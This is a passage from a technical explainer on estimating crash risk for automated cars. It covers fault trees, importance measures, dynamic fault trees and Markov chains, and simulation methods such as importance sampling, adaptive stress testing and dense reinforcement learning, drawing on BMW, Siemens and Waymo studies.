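*p*(vote) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃

Each of the three products is the probability of one minimal cut set. All three include the case in which every sensor fails, so their sum counts it three times, and the last term subtracts the two extra counts. The result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed pedestrian in 91,000 encounters. With the raw fractions of 0, 1/1000 and 2/1000, the result would have been 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is more optimistic by a factor of more than five.

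The formula multiplies the sensors' failure probabilities, so it holds only if the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues assume independence in a first analysis because camera, lidar and radar measure different things. They suggest training the three channels on separate data to support this assumption. Anything that degrades two sensors at once, such as heavy rain, would undermine it.

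The tree also models only whether each sensor detects the pedestrian early enough for a full stop. A detection that comes slightly too late counts as a complete miss, although the car would brake and hit the pedestrian at a lower speed. Werling and colleagues recommend fault trees for early estimates, when developers have little data and must rely on assumptions from previous projects, and replace them with more detailed models as measurements come in.

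### Which part to improve

A fault tree can also show which component deserves attention. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe several importance measures. The Birnbaum importance of a basic event is the probability of the top event if the basic event is certain to happen, minus the probability of the top event if it cannot happen. Risk reduction worth is the amount by which the top event's probability falls if the basic event cannot happen. For the pedestrian detector they come out as follows:

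| Sensor | Failure probability | Birnbaum importance | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misses in the test | 1/1002 | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One miss | 2/1002 | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two misses | 3/1002 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Birnbaum importance and risk reduction worth rank the sensors in opposite orders. The best sensor has the highest Birnbaum importance, because if it breaks, the car depends on both of the weaker ones. The worst sensor has the highest risk reduction worth, because making it perfect would lower the detector's failure probability the most, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁶.

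Rausand notes in *System Reliability Theory* that the literature does not always define these measures consistently, so readers of a safety analysis need to check which definition it uses. For example, risk reduction worth can be a difference, as here, or a ratio. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a version of Birnbaum's measure that uses no probabilities. It is the share of all combinations of working and failed components in which the given component determines whether the system fails. That share is one half for each of the three sensors.

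Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many analyses, fewer than a fifth of the basic events accounted for more than 90 per cent of the top event's probability. When contributions differ that much, engineers can often identify the main contributors even with imprecise data.

### Random times and uncertain numbers

So far every basic event has had one fixed probability. Stochastic fault tree analysis can relax this in two ways. It can let components fail at random times, so that their failure probability grows with use, or it can account for analysts' uncertainty about the probabilities.

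For random failure times, the usual formula is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−λ*t*)

where *F*(*t*) is the probability that the component has failed by time *t*, and λ is its failure rate. The formula assumes a constant rate, which means that an old component is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. As long as λ*t* stays below 0.1, the probability is close to λ*t*. A computer with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in one hour and a 9.5 per cent chance of failing within 10,000 hours.

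Analysts can estimate the failure rate from test drives. If a lane-detection system completes 2,000 hours without a failure, Werling and colleagues again add one to the number of failures, which gives 1/2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The benefit of redundancy depends heavily on how long a failure goes unrepaired. If two of the computers above run in parallel and either one can drive the car, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 10⁻¹⁰, provided both were working at the start. But if nobody notices and repairs the first failure, the chance that both have failed after 10,000 hours is 0.095², or 0.9 per cent, which averages 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The second computer then reduces the average failure rate about tenfold, compared with a factor of 100,000 in the single-hour calculation.

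When component failure probabilities are uncertain, analysts replace each number with a distribution. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example from the Space Shuttle risk assessment, where the estimated leakage rate of a pressure-relief disk had a median of 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and an "error factor" of 15. This means the true rate could plausibly be up to 15 times lower or higher than the median, from 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. A program draws one value from each distribution, calculates the top event's probability, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty about the components adds to uncertainty about the system.

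Some of this uncertainty comes from small samples, and some comes from using data collected on a slightly different component or in a different environment. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the second source can be much larger than the first. They therefore rank records of the same component in actual missions as the best data and standard handbooks as the last choice.

If two components share a failure-probability estimate, the program should draw one value and use it for both. Suppose a car has two identical sensors, a test of that sensor model produced no misses in 1,000 trials, and a pedestrian goes unnoticed only if both sensors miss. Drawing the two failure probabilities separately gives an average of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for a double miss. Drawing one value and squaring it gives about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. The second figure is higher because both sensors share any error in the estimate. If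 the test happened to make the model look better than it is, both will miss more often than expected.

### When the order of failures matters

An ordinary fault tree represents which components have failed but not when. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a system that has a main unit, a spare, and a switch that activates the spare. If the switch breaks after it has activated the spare, the system keeps working. If the switch breaks first, nothing can activate the spare, and the system stops as soon as the main unit fails.

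Dynamic fault trees have additional gates for such cases. A priority-AND gate's output event occurs only if the inputs fail in a fixed order, here the switch before the main unit. If the two had the same failure rate, half of all double failures would happen in this order, so an ordinary AND gate would give twice the correct probability.

A spare gate represents a replacement that takes over when the first unit fails. A hot spare runs all the time and fails at the normal rate, a warm spare fails at a lower rate until it takes over, and a cold spare cannot fail until it takes over. If the second of the two parallel computers were a cold spare with a perfect switch, the chance of losing both within 10,000 hours would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent.

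A functional dependency makes several components fail when a trigger event occurs. It can link a power supply to every computer that it feeds.

Programs usually evaluate a dynamic tree by translating it into a continuous-time Markov chain, a set of states with random jumps between them, in which the next jump depends only on the present state. Each state represents the components that have failed and, where it matters, the order in which they failed.

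In the example with the switch, suppose the main unit fails nine times per million hours, the switch fails once per million hours, and the spare is cold. The chain leaves its initial state after 100,000 hours on average, because the two rates add up to ten per million hours. In nine out of ten cases the main unit fails first, and the chain moves to a state where the spare is running. Otherwise the switch fails first, and the system then fails as soon as the main unit does.

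A chain that distinguishes every possible order of failures has 16 states for three components and almost ten million for ten. To limit this growth, programs merge equivalent states and leave out parts of the chain that cannot affect the answer.

An engineer can estimate the probability from the model by simulating many random failure histories and counting how many end in system failure. But if the true probability is one in 100 million, a million simulated histories will most likely contain no failures. A probabilistic model checker instead calculates the probability of reaching a failed state directly from the chain, with guaranteed bounds on the numerical error. These bounds don't cover errors in the inputs, so a wrong failure rate will still produce a wrong answer.

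Zeller and Montrone (2021), in *Combination of Component Fault Trees and Markov Chains to Analyze Complex, Software-controlled Systems*, write that industry rarely uses dynamic fault trees because safety engineers would first need training and companies lack a way to convert their existing models. Zeller and Montrone, who work at Siemens, propose keeping ordinary fault trees for most of a system and inserting small Markov chains only for components whose behaviour depends on their state.

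### Comparing designs for an automated car

In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019), from BMW and RWTH Aachen University, analyse the part of the car that perceives the surroundings, plans a path and controls the actuators. The top event is that the car follows an unsafe path. They rate the safety goal ASIL D, the strictest level, and take this to allow at most 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour. Because the driver may not be paying attention, the system must also keep working for some time, for example ten seconds, after a component fails.

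The comparison covers three safety concepts. In the first, three identical paths each perceive and plan, and a voter discards any single path that deviates from the others. The second pairs a full-featured nominal path with a simpler safety path that runs at the same time. A checking unit accepts the nominal trajectory only if it lies within the range that the safety path classifies as safe. The third has a main path that detects its own hardware failures and a fallback path that stays off until a switch activates it.

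Each tree has three layers. The top layer describes which functions have to fail before the car becomes dangerous. The middle layer describes how each function can fail, and the bottom layer describes how the hardware can fail. Separating the layers makes it easy to try out designs. An engineer can assign a function to a different computer, and a program rebuilds the complete tree in milliseconds.

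In the hardware layer, the order of failures matters even within one computer. Ghadhab and colleagues assume that each main computer has temporary faults, such as flipped bits, at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and permanent faults at 10⁻⁵ per hour. A safety mechanism catches 60, 90 or 99 per cent of them, depending on the integrity level. Faults it cannot catch are always dangerous, while those it normally catches are dangerous only if the mechanism has already failed.

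The study covers eight combinations of safety concept and hardware. The trees have between 168 and 305 elements, and the resulting Markov chains have between 193 and 5.2 million states. For the largest, the model checker calculated the failure probability to within 1 per cent in 12 seconds, while exploring only about 4 per cent of the states. The upper bound assumes that the system fails as soon as it enters the unexplored part, and the lower bound assumes that it never fails there. The website of Storm, the model-checking program, provides all eight trees in anonymised form on its page *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, so others can repeat the analysis.

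Five of the results show the main differences. The failure rates are averages over an operating life of 10,000 hours.

| Safety concept | Main computers | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three paths and a voter | Three | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Nominal path and safety path | Three, two of them for the safety path | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Nominal path and safety path | Two, one with stronger error checking | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
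| Main path and fallback path | Two | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Nominal path and safety path | One | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Redundant paths on a single computer do worst, since one hardware failure can disable both. Stronger error checking achieves little. It catches 99.9 per cent of faults instead of 99, but Ghadhab and colleagues assume that the additional load makes faults ten times as frequent, so it misses the same number.

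All eight designs exceed the limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, by factors of 100 to 600. The component failure rates are illustrative and the designs are only examples, so these results don't show how safe BMW's cars are. At the assumed rates, adding computers could not bring the designs under the limit, because all four actuators have to work and each fails 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Together the actuators contribute 4 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is 40 times the limit even if nothing else fails. Two larger designs, with five and eight main computers, also need seven working actuators, and both reach 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour.

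The model also shows differences that a single failure rate does not show. The design with a nominal path and three computers is as safe as the one with a main path and a fallback, but after 10,000 hours it has a 5.2 per cent chance of having failed or being restricted to reduced functions, compared with 1.6 per cent for the other design. A rule limiting a car with reduced functions to one more hour of driving would hardly improve safety, because nearly all the dangerous failures in these designs happen without a period of reduced functions first.

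### Where perception errors enter the tree

In Ghadhab and colleagues' general scheme, a function can fail for three reasons: its hardware fails, it receives bad input, or it has an internal fault. But for the calculations they assume that functions such as perception are "free of systematic (internal) faults", so the perception block can fail only if its computer breaks down, a data connection fails, or too few sensors work. The tree therefore leaves out the case where a neural network runs on sound hardware, receives a clear image and still overlooks a pedestrian.

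That choice suits an analysis of hardware, but it can leave out a large part of the risk. The pedestrian detector above fails in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. If a car had to brake for a pedestrian once every ten hours, missed detections would occur 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, about as often as all dangerous hardware failures combined in the best of the eight designs. Both figures come from illustrative examples.

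Kölbl and Leue (2018), in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, do include failures of perception software. Their tool, QuantUM, also builds the tree automatically. Engineers use SysML, a standard modelling language, to describe how each unit works and how it can fail. QuantUM then searches all reachable system states for the shortest ordered sequences of events that cause the hazard. Each sequence becomes one branch of the tree.

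The analysis compares two places to run the function that chooses between the normal and the emergency trajectory. If it runs on a separate, very reliable controller, the probability that the car loses control during a one-hour drive is 1.32 × 10⁻⁸. If it runs on the backup computer, the probability is 4.31 × 10⁻⁶, more than 300 times as high. The safer design has more causes of failure, 19 compared with 16, so the number of causes is a poor measure of risk. The second design is riskier because an undetected fault in the backup computer is enough to cause loss of control. In the safer design, that fault has to coincide with another failure, such as an error in perception.

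Kölbl and Leue then try to improve the weaker design. Detecting 99.99 instead of 99 per cent of hardware faults in the backup computer barely helps, because the trajectory-selection function still mishandles a tenth of the errors that reach it. They report that the total falls to 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ when this function also handles 99 per cent of errors correctly instead of 90. This figure looks too low, because the share of mishandled errors falls tenfold but their printed contribution falls a hundredfold, which would fit a handling rate of 99.9 per cent.

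The method does not model the neural networks inside the perception software. Kölbl and Leue name the networks' non-linearity as one reason why engineers struggle to construct fault trees by hand, but dealing with it is "not addressed in this paper". They assume that perception software fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, the same rate they assume for faults in the main computers. Zeller and Montrone similarly assume that the ultrasonic sensors in the emergency brake of a radio-controlled model car overlook obstacles at a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

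A constant hourly failure rate describes a memory chip reasonably well, since the chip can fail at any moment. A perception system can overlook a pedestrian only when one is present, and whether it does may depend on the light, the pedestrian's clothing and nearby parked cars. An hourly rate of misses therefore applies only to the mix of streets and weather in which it was measured.

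## How does simulation estimate the risk of a crash?

A fault tree combines speed, light, angle and all other circumstances into one probability of missing a pedestrian, but a simulation can keep them as variables. A program generates many traffic situations in proportion to how often they occur on the road, runs the driving system or a model of it in each one, and records how often the car crashes.

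### Why test drives are not enough

The most direct way to measure a crash rate is to drive and count crashes. Suppose a car has a probability *r* of a fatal crash in any given mile. The chance that it covers *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*rn*) when *r* is small. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *r* have to drive so far that a car with rate *r* would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through unscathed. Setting exp(−*rn*) to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so

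*n* ≈ 3 / *r*

Showing that the death rate is below one per 100 million miles therefore requires 300 million miles of driving without a death. By the same rule, a test fleet would need 20 million hours of driving for BMW's severe-injury example.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to US accident statistics. Human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the required distance was 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test the injury rate.

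The figure of 275 million miles is a lower bound, because it applies only if nobody dies during the test. A car as safe as human drivers would fail this test 19 times out of 20. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20 per cent. That takes about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors in a 95 per cent confidence interval. At the human rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take 400 years, and safer cars would need even longer.

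### From a description to a test run

Engineers describe traffic scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, perhaps with a drawing, such as "the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped halfway across the lane line". A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, such as a speed of 8 to 17 metres per second and an angle of 0 to 30 degrees for the stopped car. A concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter, so a computer or a test-track crew can run it.

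A logical scenario with ten parameters and ten values for each contains ten billion concrete scenarios, far too many to run. Ranges also don't show how often each value occurs. Werling and colleagues use ranges in the hazard analysis and later replace them with probability distributions, from which a program draws concrete scenarios at random. Situations that are more common on the road then come up more often in the simulation.

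Simulations also differ in how much of the real driving system takes part:

| Type | What reacts to the scenario | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | A simplified model of the driving system, sometimes only a few equations | Testing a design before the software exists |
| Software in the loop | The actual driving software, in a virtual car with virtual surroundings | Testing the finished program |
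| Hardware in the loop | The software on the car's own computer, which receives simulated inputs in real time | Testing timing and connections |

Werling and colleagues use the first two types. A model that calculates the outcome directly, without advancing a virtual clock in small steps, can process millions of scenarios with little effort. The real software is much slower, even on a computing cluster. The engineers can run some of the same scenarios with the model and then the actual vehicle to check that they behave alike.

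In some software-in-the-loop runs, the simulator has the exact position of every object. It adds errors and missed detections to this information, drawing them at random from distributions that engineers measured in tests, and passes the result to the driving software. The perception networks therefore do not have to process any images. Other simulators generate artificial camera or lidar data for the networks, but these data may not be realistic enough.

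### Counting crashes in random runs

The basic method is Monte Carlo simulation, which means running many random scenarios and averaging the results. If *P* is the distribution of scenarios on the road, the estimated crash probability is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *I*(*x*ᵢ), with each *x*ᵢ drawn from *P*

Here *n* is the number of runs, *x*ᵢ is the scenario in run *i*, and *I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if that run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true probability *p*, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For rare crashes, dividing this by *p* gives a relative error of about

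1 / √(*np*)

The precision of the estimate depends on how many crashes the engineers observe. The expected number is *np*, where *n* is the number of runs and *p* is the probability of a crash in each run. To estimate the risk with a relative error of 10 per cent, the engineers need 100 crashes. If the car crashes in one in a million encounters, that takes 10⁸ runs. At one second of computing per run, a single processor would need more than three years, and a thousand processors would need a little over a day.

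A standard error of 10 per cent corresponds to a 95 per cent confidence interval of about plus or minus 20 per cent. Plain Monte Carlo therefore needs about as many events as Kalra and Paddock calculated for road tests. Simulating a mile is cheaper and safer than driving it, but provides no more information about the risk of a crash.

### Making crashes more frequent

Most runs of a plain simulation are uneventful. Importance sampling is a method for generating dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in reality and correcting for this afterwards. The program draws scenarios from a different distribution *q* and multiplies each crash by a weight:

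*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ), with each *x*ᵢ drawn from *q*

The weight *P*/*q* is the ratio of the scenario's real probability to its probability in the simulation. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one of 10,000 encounters, and the automated car crashes in 1 per cent of these cases and never otherwise, so the crash probability is 10⁻⁶ per encounter. If the engineers make the sharp cut-in happen in half the runs, 20,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶. Plain Monte Carlo would need 5,000 times as many runs to produce the same number of crashes.

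The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as *q* gives every possible crash some chance of occurring. A single test can still be far off. Suppose the car also crashes in one of a million encounters without a cut-in, perhaps because it overlooks a stationary vehicle, and this doubles the true risk. Only about 10,000 of the 20,000 runs have no cut-in, so there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them contains such a crash, in which case the engineers report half the true risk. If such a crash does occur, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 50 times the true value. Importance sampling works best for failures that the engineers anticipated when they chose *q*.

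The main difficulty is finding a good *q*. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of a field that faced this problem earlier, describes the cross-entropy method, which adjusts *q* over several rounds of simulation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guaranteed error bounds for a limited number of samples, whereas the usual confidence interval requires a large sample.

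*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that subset simulation splits a rare event into more frequent stages, which avoids the need to choose *q*. A program could first estimate how often the gap to another vehicle falls below ten metres, then how often a ten-metre gap shrinks to three metres, and then how often a three-metre gap ends in a collision. If each probability is 1 per cent, their product is 10⁻⁶. With about 10,000 independent runs for each stage, the program would estimate each probability to within 10 per cent and the product to within about 17 per cent.

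### Searching for the likeliest failure

Developers who want to repair a weakness may find an example of it more useful than its exact probability. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents a method that searches for the most likely sequence of events leading to a failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high reward. The actions are disturbances in the simulated surroundings, and the program learns to cause a failure with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

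Lee tested a prototype system that prevents mid-air collisions between aircraft. One version of the method needs only the simulator's random number generator, so it works even if the tester cannot see the simulator's internal state. Another version searches for situations where one system fails and a second does not, which could help a car maker compare an old software release with a new one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the approach to cars. In its tests, deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier failures with less computation than the earlier tree search.

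Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search tends to find unhelpful crashes, including ones that no driver could avoid, such as a pedestrian stepping out directly in front of the car, and repeats of the same kind of crash. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and obtained a more varied set of failures.

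*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* objects more broadly that simulated vehicles produce "highly erroneous results" when they push the tested car into extreme situations without regard to what it could physically manage. In one set of 52 scenarios, only 4 were really distinct, and the rest differed only in objects irrelevant to the car's decisions. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that many simulators produce overly aggressive collisions because they leave out the response of real drivers, who usually notice the danger and brake or swerve before impact. The paper proposes a simulator, CrashSim, that retrieves records of real crashes similar to the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles.

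A list of failures does not estimate risk, even if the failures are realistic. Even a thorough search that finds no failures does not guarantee that none exist.

### Training traffic to cause crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a learned search for crashes with importance sampling, so that the crashes it produced could still be used to estimate the real crash rate. The tested car drives among simulated vehicles that behave like drivers in recorded traffic most of the time. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that the vehicle posing the greatest danger makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

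The weight of a complete drive is the product of the weights of all its time steps, each a tenth of a second long:

*W* = Π *P*(*u*ₖ | *s*ₖ) / *q*(*u*ₖ | *s*ₖ)

In this formula, *s*ₖ is the traffic situation at step *k*, and *u*ₖ is what the surrounding vehicles do next. If the network changed every step, small distortions would accumulate. Ratios of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiply to almost 14,000, and a few drives with very large weights would dominate the result. The network leaves most steps unchanged, so most ratios are exactly 1.

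Training such a network is hard because nearly all the data are uneventful. Feng and colleagues therefore delete the time steps in which no crash is near and join the rest, a method they call dense learning. In a preliminary experiment, a network controlled the eight vehicles closest to the tested car and was trained to make it crash. With 99.3 per cent of the time steps deleted, the network learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress. In one crash, three vehicles boxed the car in from the front and from behind on both sides.

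For the risk estimate, the network is instead trained with a reward that penalises variance in the weighted result, so it learns to produce the crashes that make the estimate precise. The table shows how many test drives it took to estimate the tested car's crash rate to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence.

| Test | Drives in ordinary traffic | Drives in trained traffic | Reduction factor |
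|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane motorway, the car crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of drives in ordinary traffic and, before weighting, in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of drives in trained traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in trained traffic, but the number of drives needed fell only by a factor of 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights. The test needed nearly 300 of them to reach the precision that 30 equally weighted crashes would give.

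In the track tests, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on an empty track while a computer added virtual vehicles to its surroundings. The car reacted to these vehicles as if they were there, and colliding with them caused no damage.

Feng and colleagues concluded from a mathematical analysis that training a network on drives it controls itself could make the test underestimate the crash rate, so they designed their method to collect training data with a fixed policy. For comparison, they also trained a network on its own drives. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. The estimate from the fixed-policy version agreed with the result of 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. A tester who uses the method to avoid running that many drives cannot check the estimate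 this way.

The result is unbiased in the sense that it matches the crash rate in the simulated ordinary traffic. If the simulated drivers differ from real ones, the accelerated test reproduces the error. The experiments also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, though Feng and colleagues expect that the method could include weather and lighting.

By October 2026 the same research group had built the method into a proposed test for independent examiners, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The test has two parts. In the first, which resembles a driving test for humans, the car must handle set situations, such as following another vehicle or responding to a cut-in, at several levels of difficulty. The second uses importance sampling to estimate the car's crash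 rate in simulated traffic. Examiners treat the car as a black box, so the manufacturer does not have to disclose how it works.

Liu and colleagues include ordinary situations in their tests because, in a study they cite, more than 90 per cent of automated cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Because they define behavioural safety for a car that works without errors, the tests concentrate on decisions, such as whether the car lingers in another driver's blind spot or brakes so hard that the vehicle behind hits it.

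### BMW's half-blocked lane

Werling and colleagues combine separate measurements of the car's parts instead of using the black-box approach. In their worked example, a stopped car blocks part of the lane. Their hazard analysis allowed the automated car to miss one in two million such obstacles. They then simulate how often a design with three sensors would hurt someone. They chose the numbers for clarity, sometimes at the expense of realism, and the numbers do not describe the car BMW sells.

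The design triggers an emergency stop using the same two-out-of-three vote among camera, lidar and radar as the pedestrian detector. Werling and colleagues now model the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle, instead of counting late detections as complete misses.

The engineers first find out what influences that distance. They test a low and a high value of four candidate factors: the stopped car's sideways offset, its angle, the automated car's speed, and rain. In one plan, they start with all four at the low value and raise one at a time, which makes 5 combinations. They repeat each 20 times, for 100 track tests, and find an effect of offset and speed but not of angle. In the other plan, they test all 16 combinations six times each. With these 96 tests, they find that angle matters too, and that its effect depends on speed.

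The data come from a formula the authors made up, so the correct answer is known:

*y* = 3 + *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ − 2*x*₂*x*₃ + noise

Here *x*₁ is the offset, *x*₂ the angle and *x*₃ the speed, each coded as −1 for low and +1 for high. At low speed, the two terms that contain the angle cancel. The one-at-a-time plan changed the angle only at low speed, so no number of repetitions would have revealed the angle's effect.

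Next, the engineers need to know how often each combination of circumstances occurs. Data from customers' cars supply the distribution of speeds, angles, offsets and intrusion depths (how far the stopped vehicle reaches into the lane). The engineers fit these variables jointly because they are related; depth and offset, for instance, have a correlation of 0.24. In the example, 72 per cent of the stopped vehicles are cars and 28 per cent are lorries, and each type has its own distribution.

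Customers' cars carry an older generation of sensors, so their data cannot show how well the new sensors work. The engineers therefore stage the scenario 1,000 times on a test track, with circumstances drawn from the fleet distribution. One sensor never misses the obstacle, another misses it once and the third misses it twice. The other runs show how the detection distance varies with offset, angle and speed. For one sensor, these three factors explain about 48 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the distance, and the model treats the rest as random noise.

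The simulation uses a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows lead from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Each variable has a probability distribution for every combination of values of its direct predecessors. To simulate one encounter, the program follows the arrows, drawing first the type of vehicle, then the circumstances, and then three detection distances from distributions that depend on those circumstances. Because speed influences all three distances, when one sensor detects the obstacle late, the others tend to as well. A fault tree that treats the sensors as independent would leave out this correlation.

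The rest is braking physics. Each sensor requests a stop as soon as it has detected the obstacle and the distance to it is no more than

*d*(safe) = *v*²/(2*a*) + *vT* + *m*

where *v* is the car's speed, *a* its deceleration, *T* its reaction time and *m* a safety margin. Suppose the car drives at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), brakes at 7 m/s², reacts in half a second and keeps a margin of one metre. The safe distance is 24.6 metres. If the sensors detect the obstacle at 40, 20 and 12 metres, they request a stop at 24.6, 20 and 12 metres. The second request triggers the brakes, so the relevant distance is the middle one, 20 metres. The car covers 7.5 metres while it reacts, and if control errors cost another half metre, 12 metres remain for braking. The speed at impact is then

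√(*v*² − 2*a* × 12) = √(225 − 168) = 7.5 metres per second

or 27 km/h. A model that knows only success and failure would have counted this as a collision at the full 54 km/h.

The program uses the impact speed and the masses of the two vehicles to calculate how much each vehicle's speed changes. A car that hits a stationary car of equal mass at 27 km/h loses half its speed, but a two-tonne car that hits a stationary 18-tonne lorry at the same speed loses nine-tenths of it. The program then uses curves fitted to accident data to convert these changes into the probability that someone in either vehicle is severely or fatally injured.

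Werling and colleagues run 10⁵ simulated encounters and obtain an average injury probability of 5.60 × 10⁻⁵, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ± 1.08 × 10⁻⁵. The car meets the scenario 0.02 times per hour, so the injury rate is

0.02 × 5.60 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is more than seven times the rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ assumed for human drivers in all scenarios combined, so this scenario alone is enough to make the design fail.

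Werling and colleagues get a narrower interval than the plain Monte Carlo formula would give because they average the probability of injury over all runs, instead of deciding at random whether each collision injures someone. With 10⁵ runs and an injury probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, counting injuries would give five or six cases and an uncertainty of over 80 per cent. Averaging reduces the uncertainty to 19 per cent. Counting would need about 18 times as many runs to achieve the same.

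The interval accounts only for sampling randomness, not for a wrong distribution or a missing arrow in the network. It is also reliable only if the runs include enough of the worst cases. At the miss rates from the track tests, at least two sensors overlook the obstacle completely about once in 91,000 encounters, so 10⁵ runs contain about one such case. For slower simulations with the real software, Werling and colleagues recommend importance sampling or methods that split rare events into stages.

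### Finding out what drives the risk

After the simulation, Werling and colleagues use sensitivity analysis to find which inputs contribute most to the risk. Plots of the simulated encounters show that the car's own speed matters most. At higher speed, the sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs more room to stop. More precise brake control would hardly reduce the risk.

The designers reject two obvious remedies. Sensors that did not wait to confirm a detection would react faster, but the car would brake more often for obstacles that do not exist. A lower top speed would make the system unavailable too often. In the fleet data, the stopped vehicle is usually between lanes because the neighbouring lane is congested, so the designers instead limit how much faster than that lane the car may drive. They calculate how small changes to this limit affect the risk, and adjust the limit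 until the total risk is within the budget. The paper does not give the limit or the new risk. It reports that the real system performs within expectations on the road, but gives no figures to compare with the predictions.

Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality* (2024) describes a similar analysis, with a similar conclusion, for vehicles that cut in on the motorway. Exida, the safety consultancy of one of the BMW paper's authors, did the analysis. The car's estimated risk was far above the target when the simulation covered all traffic conditions. It met the target only when the engineers restricted the most influential factors, such as the difference in speed between the car and the vehicle cutting in. The engineers propose that the car monitor the surrounding traffic and hand supervision back to the driver when conditions leave the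 permitted range.

The exida team reports a p-value below 10⁻³⁴ for the restricted case, which means the result would be almost impossible if the simulated car were as dangerous as human drivers. The p-value reflects how many simulations the team ran. The team based the network's distributions on experience because manufacturers had not released their fleet data, and running more simulations cannot make those distributions more accurate.

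### Replaying fatal crashes

Engineers can start from real crashes instead of generating them at random. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, examined fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. They used police records to reconstruct how the vehicles had moved before impact in 72 crashes. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's driving system and simulated what would have happened.

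They distinguish the initiator, who made the unexpected move that led to the crash, from the responder, who had to react to it:

| Role of Waymo's system | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Responder | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

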